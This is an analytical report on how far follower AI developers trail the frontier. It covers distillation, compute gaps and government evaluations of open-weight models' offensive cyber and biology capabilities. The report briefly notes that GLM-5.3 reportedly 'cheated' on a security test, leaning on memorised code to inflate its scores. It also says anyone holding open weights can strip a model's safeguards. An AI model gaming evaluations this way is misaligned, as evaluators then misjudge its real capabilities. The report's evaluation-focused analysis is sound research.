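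**Post-training an existing model** avoids the long training run. Developers train a *base model* on trillions of tokens of text (*pre-training*), and later rounds of training (*post-training*) can turn the same base into several releases. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro from K3 in 14 weeks. Both models have 2.8 trillion parameters, but K3.1 Pro scores 3.5 points higher on *JFinBench* (2026), which tests models on Japanese financial certification exams. Z.ai likewise built GLM-5.3 on the base of GLM-5.2. Post-training uses little text, about 0.3 trillion of the 8.5 trillion tokens for A.X K2, although a token can take more computing power at this stage if the model has to generate it first.

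A developer can get only so much out of one base model. Across nine open-weight models in *JFinBench*, scores correlate strongly with total size (0.82), though there are exceptions, such as a version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash that beat three models with about twice its parameters. According to genaiassembling's summary of K3's technical report, open-weight developers had spent two years scaling up post-training while most of their base models stayed at around a trillion parameters. Moonshot nearly tripled the size of its base model for K3.

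**Distillation**, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is the compute saving that most clearly favours followers, because a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from except one of its own.

### How much of the catch-up is distillation?

Distillation takes little data. DeepSeek transferred much of R1's ability to smaller models with about 800,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting Claude's outputs on a large scale. MiniMax alone allegedly made at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At a guess of 10,000 tokens per exchange, that is 100 billion tokens, which is 25 times DeepSeek's 4 billion but only 0.6% of the text Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on.

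How much capability comes across depends on the test and on the size of the student. Epoch AI compares R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, with versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that DeepSeek had distilled from it:

| Model | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (school competition maths) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (37 billion) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
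| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A distilled model a twenty-fifth the size of R1 kept most of R1's score on MATH but less than half on GPQA. Measuring the savings on MATH alone would make it seem that distillation makes up for a tenfold compute gap many times over.

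On broader sets of tests, Epoch AI finds that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini, a smaller and probably distilled model, only about 56% of the time, though the mini does much worse on some benchmarks. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it. This is consistent with the unexplained factor of 6 or 7 above, but does not rule out a contribution from the other savings.

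Two US House committees make a stronger claim. In November 2026, after a seven-month joint investigation, the Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The chairmen write that federal investigators found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs from these models. This is good evidence that distillation happened and that developers hid it, but much weaker evidence of how much it helped, because the number of harvested outputs doesn't determine how much a model improved from them. The committees also consulted American frontier developers, who have a commercial interest in the findings.

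Anastasios Angelopoulos, the chief executive of Arena, told The Information that Kimi K3 challenges the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by distillation. K3 had just beaten every American model on Arena's front-end coding list, which is hard to do by imitation alone. It also had little time to learn from its strongest rivals, since Claude Fable 5 had been public for 37 days and GPT-5.6 Sol for seven. Moonshot could have learned from older models and improved on what it learned through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and trains on its own successful attempts. According to Epoch AI, distillation can't replace reinforcement learning, so a follower still has to build the practice tasks and pay for the compute.

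American companies also use Chinese models. Thinking Machines, a US start-up, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, and Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent, according to Fortune (2026). Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, so neither case involves stealth, but both weaken the idea that capability flows only from America to China.

scaling01 tried to date the start of large-scale distillation by looking for the moment when Chinese progress sped up unnaturally. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025. But scaling01 didn't think much of this method, and listed other explanations that fit equally well: catching up is easier than leading, the index covers skills that are easy to train for, and the two fastest Chinese developers may simply have been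 lucky. The same post still attributes some part of the gains to distillation, without putting a number on it. That is about as far as the public evidence goes.

### Will the capability gap widen?

A compute gap produces a lag, but a constant compute gap doesn't produce a growing one. Suppose that capability depends on *effective compute*, meaning the number of operations multiplied by how efficiently a developer uses them. If the leader has R times as much effective compute as the follower, and the leader's grows by a factor of g each year, then

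lag in years = log(R) / log(g).

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of compute spending at three times a year for OpenAI and four for Anthropic. Taking three, and another factor of three for efficiency, gives g = 9. A lag of six months then means R = 3, so the follower's savings would have already shrunk a raw gap of ten or more to an effective gap of three. If R stays at 3, so does the six-month lag. Each doubling of R adds just under four months. (This treats total spending as a stand-in for training compute, so the numbers are only illustrative.)

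The case for a widening gap is that R is about to rise. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which China had about 2 million. If China received only Huawei's chips in 2026, it would end the year with 2.9 million, while Nvidia's output alone would raise the world total to 43 million. China's share would fall from 10% to below 7%, which by the formula adds about two months of lag. Revenue and spending also support this case. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 budget.

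The savings could shrink as well. If the leaders keep their strongest models to themselves or to selected customers, followers have less to distill from. And if AI models come to do much of the research, the companies with the most chips can run the most AI researchers, which would widen the gap even if the ratio of compute stayed the same. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap may be widening, though his company has reason to say otherwise.

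A counterargument is that China won't receive only Huawei's chips. Smugglers supplied about a third of its compute through 2025, Chinese companies can rent chips abroad, and the US has already loosened its export controls once. Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) should ease too. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026, although Nvidia's chips will by then get more out of each gigabyte. TIME points out that China has plenty of electricity for any chips it gets. The leaders' compute growth may also slow. Their compute has been growing faster than the world's chip supply because they have been taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI expects this to become harder within a few years, after which their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production.

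In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI takes a position between the two. It thinks that compute decides which companies can compete at the frontier, and that efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold shortfall. It found that the gap in training compute had grown, though not dramatically, and guessed that the gap in total compute had stayed about the same, which would explain why the capability gap had too. It thought the capability gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. It made no firm prediction beyond that, because too much depends on export policy, smuggling and how hard China's government pushes.

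The lags measured since the essay came out in April 2026 show no clear trend in either direction, so they don't contradict it. If the lag is growing by two months a year, the yearly increase would be about as large as the uncertainty in any single model's lag, so it could take until 2028 to show up clearly.

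## How far behind are followers in cyber and biological capabilities?

The best open-weight models of mid-2026 trailed the frontier in cyber capability by about four to seven months. That is close to the general lag, but a single model's lag in cyber can differ a lot from its general lag. In biology, public measurements are too limited to estimate the lag.

Safety policy deals with particular dangers, so it needs a separate figure for each. A developer's *safety framework* is its published policy on which capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. It typically sets a *capability threshold* for each danger, a level of skill at which the developer must add stronger protection. A model can cross the threshold for cyberattacks even if its average score is unremarkable. CAISI (2026) put GLM-5.2's overall lag at six months but judged its cyber capability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6,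 released only four months before GLM-5.2. In contrast, cybersecurity was among DeepSeek V4 Pro's weakest subjects.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes the cyber lag as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have that long to find and fix flaws before a model with the same skills, and without the same safeguards, is available to everyone. (Strictly, this window is a forward-looking lag, while AISI's measurements look backward.)

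### AISI's study of July 2026

AISI ran two kinds of test on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, each a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out.

The *narrow tasks* each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or solving a cryptography problem. AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks to allow comparison with earlier results. Of these, 18 suit a technically trained person with little security experience, 25 someone with one to three years in the field, 19 someone with three to ten years, and 8 experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

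A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network that the model has to attack from start to finish without help. AISI's main one, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI compared the average number of steps completed.

| Open-weight model | Narrow tasks | "The Last Ones" |
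| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Level with Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |

AISI puts the lag at four to seven months. Its earlier internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 found a lag of six to ten months.

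That summary fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. Sonnet 4.5 was not at the cyber frontier when Anthropic released it, so the frontier had already passed V4 Pro's level on the simulated network. V4 Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months there, which is within the range for 2025. The evidence that the gap has narrowed comes mostly from the narrow tasks and from GLM-5.2.

AISI treats its ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has few of them. It also can't tell why a model stalls. The model may lack the hacking skill for the next step or be unable to keep a long plan going. If planning is the problem, a follower could improve at cyberattacks by getting better at long tasks in general, without any security training.

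AISI probably underestimates the open-weight models slightly, because it didn't tune its tests to get the most out of them. The token limit seems to matter less, because AISI matched the open-weight models to the same closed models when it ran all 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each.

The open-weight models were also cheaper than the older closed models they matched. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro $0.28. A lag in months doesn't capture this price difference. On those tasks, a fixed budget covers about 45 times as many runs of V4 Pro as of Opus 4.5.

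GLM-5.2 matched models from before the leap that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. AISI warned that it could not predict from its result whether open-weight models would make the same leap.

### Kimi K3

The next strong open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, did not appear to repeat it. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 together in July, using only a selection of tests because of how it was hosted. On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven.

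UK AISI and CAISI concluded from the one success that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own if directed to and given initial access. Real networks are usually harder to attack than "The Last Ones", which has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its builders put there on purpose.

The other test was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, which uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. An *exploit* is a working attack on such a flaw, and models earn points for how far they get towards a complete one. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. (CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% two weeks earlier, so small differences on this test mean little.)

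The most severe outcome on ExploitBench is full code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it on about 20. K3 still earned a third of the available points, so an average score does not show this difference.

UK AISI and CAISI did not give the lag in months, but K3's score of zero implies a minimum. In May, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 tasks, when almost no other model had managed any. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview 3.3 months before K3 came out, so K3 was at least that far behind on this skill. The lag could be much longer, because a score of zero doesn't show how close K3 came to succeeding.

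### GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, after a two-week delay for extra safety testing. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as K3. CAISI's assessment, published on September 17, nevertheless found that it was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. CAISI estimated that it trailed the frontier by about four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

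Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both date from April. If GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had matched Mythos Preview by August, it would have repeated the largest recent leap in AI cyber capability in about four months. The test results conflict. Most compare GLM-5.3 with either Mythos Preview or its June successor, Mythos 5, which Anthropic makes available only to vetted organisations.

| Test | Who ran it | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
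| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym (confirming flaws in software) | Z.ai | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks solved in two hours | Z.ai | 105 | Mythos 5: 181 |
| Attack-development tasks solved in six hours | Z.ai | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |
| Attempts that produced a working attack | Anthropic | 12% | Mythos: 14% |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios completed at least once | Irregular | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a different set |

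The first four rows are the company's own figures, as Baptista and Chen reported them. As an outside check on the general picture, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai's ExploitBench score is likewise 2.3 to 2.5 times the scores GLM-5.2 received in CAISI's tests.

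### Did GLM-5.3 match Mythos Preview?

The best evidence that it did comes from Anthropic. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete attacks without help. The 12% and 14% in the table come from their tests, and the 14% is most likely Mythos Preview's, since they use that model for comparison. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6, a frontier model from February 2026, had a success rate of almost zero at developing attacks by itself. In several hundred attempts, it turned the flaws it had found in one version of Firefox into working attacks only twice.

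Anthropic has a commercial interest in warnings about open-weight rivals, but also in not telling customers that a free model nearly equals its restricted one. These interests conflict, which probably makes the figure more believable.

Z.ai's own results are weaker evidence of a match than they look. The tie on CyberGym means little because, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes, Mythos Preview had already come close to the test's maximum score. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3's 54.4% seems close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, but the two scores come from different set-ups. Z.ai lists Mythos 5 at 78.0%, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview on tests of this kind. Mythos Preview would therefore probably score well above 57% in the set-up behind Z.ai's figures, which would leave GLM-5.3 clearly behind it.

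In the timed test, GLM-5.3 fell further behind Mythos 5 when both had more time. It solved 58% as many tasks as Mythos 5 in two hours and 53% as many in six. With the four extra hours, GLM-5.3 solved 25 more tasks and Mythos 5 solved 66 more.

The multi-stage scenarios are the clearest evidence against GLM-5.3 matching Mythos Preview. Irregular, an AI security research company, builds them from real incidents, and a model has to carry an attack through several dependent stages. GLM-5.3 finished 3 of the 13 scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. For other models, Epoch AI reports the share of all runs that succeeded, which was 29.2% for Mythos Preview, 36.7% for Mythos 5 and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. Even if GLM-5.3 had succeeded in every run of its three scenarios, its share would be 23%, and it probably failed in many of those runs. It was therefore below Mythos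 Preview, as long as the scenarios were similar. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3's results followed a progression that Irregular had first seen in closed models with GPT-5.2, which was about eight months old when GLM-5.3 came out.

### Epoch's cyber index

Epoch AI's cyber index (Cyber-ECI) covers the widest range of tests. It combines about 15 cyber benchmarks using a modified version of the method behind Epoch's general index. The benchmarks include AISI's narrow tasks and ranges, ExploitBench, CyberGym and Irregular's scenarios. Most measure how well a model turns a flaw into a working attack, and only one focuses on defence.

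On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Counting from GLM-5.3's launch in August, that estimate corresponds to the frontier of January or February 2026.

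Together, these two findings suggest that GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are roughly nine to ten months of ordinary progress apart, if the frontier was on its trend line in January and February. Mythos Preview scored in April what the trend would have reached in about November. The wide interval for Mythos Preview extends the range to 5 to 16 months, but even five months is a substantial gap.

CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag and Epoch's estimate of six to seven months may be consistent with the same level of skill, if GLM-5.3 was better than Opus 4.6 and worse than Mythos Preview. The lag would then depend on which of those two models it is measured from, as it did with R1. In mid-August, Mythos Preview was 4.3 months old and Opus 4.6 was 6.3 months old.

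The mix of tests probably adds to the difference. GLM-5.3 did best at developing an attack on a single flaw and worse at long attacks across a network, as GLM-5.2 did in AISI's tests. An index that combines both kinds of test will put GLM-5.3 further behind than Anthropic's test, which measures only attacks on individual flaws. Epoch's index also includes tests that OpenAI and Anthropic run privately, so GLM-5.3's score is probably based on fewer results than its American rivals' scores are.

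Memorised answers, by contrast, could have raised GLM-5.3's scores. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model was helped by code it had reconstructed from memory. This can inflate the result of any test built on open-source software. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so it is unclear how much this favours GLM-5.3.

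On balance, GLM-5.3 did not match Mythos Preview. It got much of the way there in turning a known flaw into a working attack, but in long, multi-stage attacks it was closer to the frontier models from around the turn of the year. For a capability threshold that concerns attack development, the forward-looking lag was about four and a half months, from Mythos Preview's announcement to GLM-5.3's launch. This assumes that getting much of the way to Mythos Preview is good enough.

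The skill is useful outside the benchmarks. Epoch AI reported on October 29 that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each, using flaws for which fixes existed but had not yet reached users. Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so any capable user can get roughly the same performance from an open-weight model as it shows in tests.

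Defenders used the window. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that the programme found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Epoch AI points out that part of this may reflect money more than the model, since the programme came with up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models. Older models were already good at finding flaws. The start-up AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of internet software, got only one minor vulnerability from Mythos Preview.

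Followers may therefore be much closer to the frontier in finding flaws than in exploiting them. When Epoch AI reviewed the evidence in June, it knew of no unsaturated test of finding flaws in source code, so nobody could measure that lag well. A short lag would be good news for defenders, who need to find flaws but rarely need to exploit them.

### Biology

The evidence on biology is much weaker. AISI's July study, the joint test of Kimi K3 and the assessments of GLM-5.3 cover only cyber capability. AISI says its results don't support inferences about other capabilities.

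CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions to test the model's safeguards. It recorded whether GLM-5.2 answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were right. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models, and less often than other Chinese models. Nonsense would have got the same result as equally detailed expert advice, so these results can't be used to infer a lag in capability.

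General science tests include some biology. GPQA and FrontierScience both mix it with physics and chemistry. These are CAISI's scores from July:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA-Diamond | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| FrontierScience | 74.5% | 79.5% | 79.0% | 83.0% |

GPQA is saturated, with every model in the table above 90%, so the closeness of GLM-5.2's score to Opus 4.8's doesn't show that the lag is small. On FrontierScience, the error margins are about three points, and the gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. Neither test has a separately reported biology score, so strong physics could offset weak biology. Both tests also consist of exam-style questions with short answers. They don't measure practical help, such as working out why a laboratory procedure has failed, which is largely what concerns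 about biological misuse are about.

Followers could be closer to the frontier in biology than in cyber, or further behind. A program can check automatically whether a cyberattack worked, so developers can generate many practice tasks and train on the results. GLM-5.3's rapid gain over GLM-5.2 shows how quickly a follower can improve at such a skill. Checking practical biology work takes more time and money, because someone has to run an experiment or ask an expert. That should slow both leaders and followers, but followers have fewer chips and less money for expert graders, which suggests a longer lag in practical biology. Textbook knowledge, however, is in every developer's training data, and followers are already close on exam questions.

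The lag in biology therefore can't be inferred from the cyber lag or the general one. A separate comparison of biological risks, like the one DeepSeek's policy requires, would need to test practical skill in both follower and frontier models. Exam scores can show that a model is not far behind in knowledge, but not that it is safely behind in the ability to help someone do harm.

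## How far behind are Meta, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral?

In the summer of 2026, Meta and xAI trailed the frontier by two to three months on the Artificial Analysis index and by about six months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Mistral was more than a year behind in April and has since narrowed the gap, though it is hard to say by how much. Amazon's newest model is perhaps six months behind. Microsoft has published too little for a reliable estimate.

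Epoch AI and CAISI don't publish lags for these five companies, so the lags in the table come from applying strict matching to published scores. Under strict matching, the lag is the time since a leader first released a model that scored at least as high as the company's model.

| Developer | Model | Released (2026) | Result | First leading model at that level | Lag at release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
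| xAI | Grok 4.6 | August 12 | ECI 156.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex (February) | 6.2 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | August 12 | Artificial Analysis 61 | Claude Fable 5 (June) | 2.1 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | August 5 | ECI 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex (February) | 5.9 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2 | Artificial Analysis 61 | Claude Fable 5 (June) | 2.8 months |
| Amazon | Ergo | December 1 | Level with Fable 5 on the Progress Index | Claude Fable 5 (June) | 5.8 months |
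| Microsoft | MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2 | Level with Opus 4.6 on one coding test, by Microsoft's account | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 3.8 months |
| Mistral | Medium 3.5 | April 28 | ECI 142.5 | o1 (December 2024) | 16.3 months |
| Mistral | Large 4 | October | Artificial Analysis 26 (newer, harder version) | Claude Fable 5 (June) or earlier | At least 4 months |

The ECI scores come from Epoch AI's September 1 edition, and the two scores of 61 come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). Artificial Analysis ranked Grok 4.6 level with GPT-5.6 Sol, but on the ECI it trails by 4.9 points, or about four months of progress at the usual pace. The two indices differed in the same way on Kimi K3, and the likely cause is again Artificial Analysis' heavy weighting of coding and agent tasks.

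### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025. In the May 2026 data from Epoch AI it scored 147.4, level with OpenAI's o3 at 147.3. The only earlier model that might have scored higher was o3-pro, which OpenAI had released a month before, so Grok 4's lag was at most one month. In the September edition Grok 4 slipped to 146.9, just below o3, and its lag became 2.8 months. A difference of half a point is well inside the error margins, so "level with the frontier" is a fair description either way.

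Grok 4 was an improvement on a company that was already fairly close. Grok 3 had trailed by 3.7 months, counting from April 2025, when xAI opened it to programmers. (Counting from February, when xAI first presented it, the lag was 2.0 months.)

xAI lost that position four weeks after Grok 4's release, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and moved the frontier up by about three points. The next xAI model to score higher than Grok 4 on the ECI was Grok 4.20, in February 2026. The frontier had passed Grok 4's level ten months before that, and Grok 4.20 cut the lag to three months.

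### Muse Spark

Meta's change was larger. Llama 3.1 405B was about five weeks behind the frontier in July 2024 on Epoch's September scores, or ten weeks on the October 2025 scores. Its successor, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 133.0 in April 2025 and was 6.7 months behind on release. Meta then published no stronger model for a year. On April 7, 2026, Maverick was still Meta's best model on the ECI, 25.5 points below GPT-5.4 Pro and 18.8 months behind the frontier.

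Muse Spark came out the next day. Epoch first scored it at 155.1, within three points of GPT-5.4 Pro, for a lag of two months. As more results came in, Epoch lowered the score to 152.6, which widened the gap to six points and the lag to 4.6 months. Even on the lower score, the release cut Meta's lag by more than 14 months.

Artificial Analysis saw the same jump. Muse Spark scored 52 on its index, among the five best models it had tested, against 18 for Llama 4 Maverick and 13 for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote that Muse Spark "essentially closes the gap" in a single release. Part of the jump comes from step-by-step reasoning, which Muse Spark used and the two Llama models did not.

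Meta's earlier scores gave no sign of this. Meta gained about 4 points in the eight and a half months between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4. Extending that trend to April 2026 would have given a score of about 139, which the frontier had reached in December 2024.

Training compute predicted rank somewhat better, at least for xAI, but still not very well. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, about 160 times as much as Llama 4 Maverick, which came out the same week. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released two months earlier, scored three points above Grok 3 with a tenth of its compute. The chip shortage that limits Chinese developers evidently wasn't what held xAI back, so a different training method could be enough to move it forward quickly.

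### xAI and Meta since the summer

xAI released Grok 4.5 on July 8 and Grok 4.6 on August 12. The company now belongs to Musk's SpaceX, and Artificial Analysis lists it as SpaceXAI. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July, 1.2 in August and 1.3 in September. OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2* reports that the first Muse Spark scored 43 on the Artificial Analysis index, version 1.1 scored 51 and version 1.2 scored 54, all on the same version of the index. The best model at the time scored 61.

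Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described the August releases from xAI and Meta as a mix of performance and price that would have been hard to imagine from either company a year earlier. Musk told followers that Grok 4.7 would come in three to four weeks and beat every existing model.

Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI* scores Grok 4.7 at 35 and Grok 4.6 at 31. Its *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* scores GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, at 57 on the same index.

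These scores look like a collapse, since Grok 4.6 had scored 61 at the start of September. Most of the fall comes from the index, which Artificial Analysis made harder twice in the autumn:

| Version of the index | Grok 4.6 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2 | 61 | – | 66 |
| Version 4.3 (September) | 44 | 53 | 53 |
| Version 5.0.1 (November) | 31 | 57 | – |

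The last Grok score is for a higher reasoning setting than the other two. In version 4.3, Artificial Analysis replaced one command-line test with a harder edition and added a test with private questions. Version 5 changed most of the other tests. Raschka, who keeps a gallery of model designs, stores the two sets of scores separately because differences between them reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

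The version change probably also explains why Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October but 46 to 47 in December. If so, Moonshot's model was two points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the old tests and is about ten points behind on the new ones.

Grok 4.6's distance from the best model in the table also grew, from 5 points to 9 to 26, although the model stayed the same. Either the old tests missed much of xAI's gap, or the new ones exaggerate it. The ECI result, which put Grok 4.6 six months behind in August, fits the first explanation better.

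Matching doesn't yet work on version 5, because it needs scores for older frontier models. Of the 15 xAI entries on Artificial Analysis's page, only four have a score. Grok 4.7's lag in months is therefore unknown. Meta's newest model, Muse Wonder, came out in October, too late for Epoch's September edition. The last reliable position for Meta is that of Muse Spark 1.3, which scored 48 on version 4.3, ahead of Grok 4.6 at 44, as Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3 vs Grok 4.6* shows. Claude Fable 5, from June, was the first model above it on both September versions, so its lag of 2.8 months at least survived the first change of tests. (That score of 48 belongs to a setting that Meta first offered only to partners. The public one scored 45.)

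### Amazon and Mistral

Amazon's only model on the ECI is Nova Pro, from December 2024. It scored 123.9, below the original GPT-4, which makes its lag 20.7 months. Even the upper end of its wide error range is barely above GPT-4's score.

Rohit Prasad, then Amazon's AI chief, told the journalist Alex Heath that benchmarks had become noisy and didn't show what models can really do. Heath pointed out that this view suited Amazon, whose previous flagship ranked 79th on Arena at the time. Nova 2.0 Pro, previewed in December 2025, gained 30 points on the Artificial Analysis index and came close to the top group without joining it, according to The Decoder. In June 2026, Amazon conceded that its models lagged those of OpenAI and Anthropic but said it could catch up, according to The Next Web's *Amazon admits its AI models lag behind OpenAI and Anthropic*. The same article puts Amazon's commitment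 to Anthropic at up to $33 billion, and a rise in the value of that stake added $16.8 billion to a single quarter's earnings.

Ergo, which Amazon released with open weights on December 1, is the company's attempt to catch up. LLM Reference's *Amazon Web Services (AWS) AI* lists its price as $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo solved 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85% at ten times the cost. Opus 5.5's odds of success were about three times Ergo's, and it was already more than two months old when Ergo was released. Kimi K3.1 Pro also beat Ergo on two coding tests.

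The Progress Index result in the table, reported by EconoTimes, shows a shorter lag for Amazon. If that holds up, Amazon has gone from one of the longest lags of any large developer to a typical one. But both the index and the model are only weeks old.

Mistral's gap has lasted longer, and on the ECI it grew with each major release. Mistral Large 2 was 3.5 months behind in July 2024, Medium 3 was 7.8 months behind in May 2025, and Medium 3.5 was 16.3 months behind in April 2026. Medium 3.5 scored only 0.2 points below OpenAI's o1, and its lag would be 12.9 months if it had scored slightly above o1. It is a mid-sized model, but no other Mistral model scores higher.

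Mistral Large 4 scores 26 on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index (Artificial Analysis, *Mistral*), compared with 5 for Mistral Medium 3.5 (Artificial Analysis, *Mistral Medium 3.5の知能、性能、料金の分析*), but it is still 31 points behind GPT-6 Astra. It is weakest in science and coding, where it scores 13.0 and 18.9, compared with 40.6 for office-type knowledge work, according to Raschka's breakdown.

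Turning that into months takes some guesswork. Grok 4.6 scores five points more than Large 4 on version 5, and Claude Fable 5 was ahead of Grok 4.6 on both September versions. If that order holds on the new tests, the frontier passed Large 4's level by June 9 at the latest, and the lag is at least four months. If Grok 4.6 only matches the frontier of February, as its ECI score suggests, the lag is eight months or more. The longer lag seems more likely, given how far behind Mistral had been.

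### Microsoft

Until recently, Microsoft was known for Phi, a family of small open-weight models trained partly on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Phi-4, released in December 2024, scored 131.0 on the ECI, one point above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That score implies a lag of three months, which is hard to believe for such a small model. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that open-weight developers optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, and Phi-4 may be an example.

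Microsoft's first flagship reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, appeared on June 2, 2026, almost 21 months after OpenAI's first. Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026) reports that it was available only in private preview, and that Microsoft claimed it matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Opus 4.6 was then 3.8 months old. Microsoft's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* also reports a score of 97.0% on the AIME 2025 mathematics exam, which is saturated, and a human preference test against Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's cheaper model.

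All of this evidence comes from Microsoft, which also chose the tests and the rivals, so 3.8 months is closer to a minimum than an estimate. Epoch's September edition has no score for the model, which Microsoft markets on its "mid-weight price". Microsoft also offers a cybersecurity model as part of its system for finding and fixing software flaws, but a general index is a poor guide to how good such a specialised model is.

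### How often the order changes

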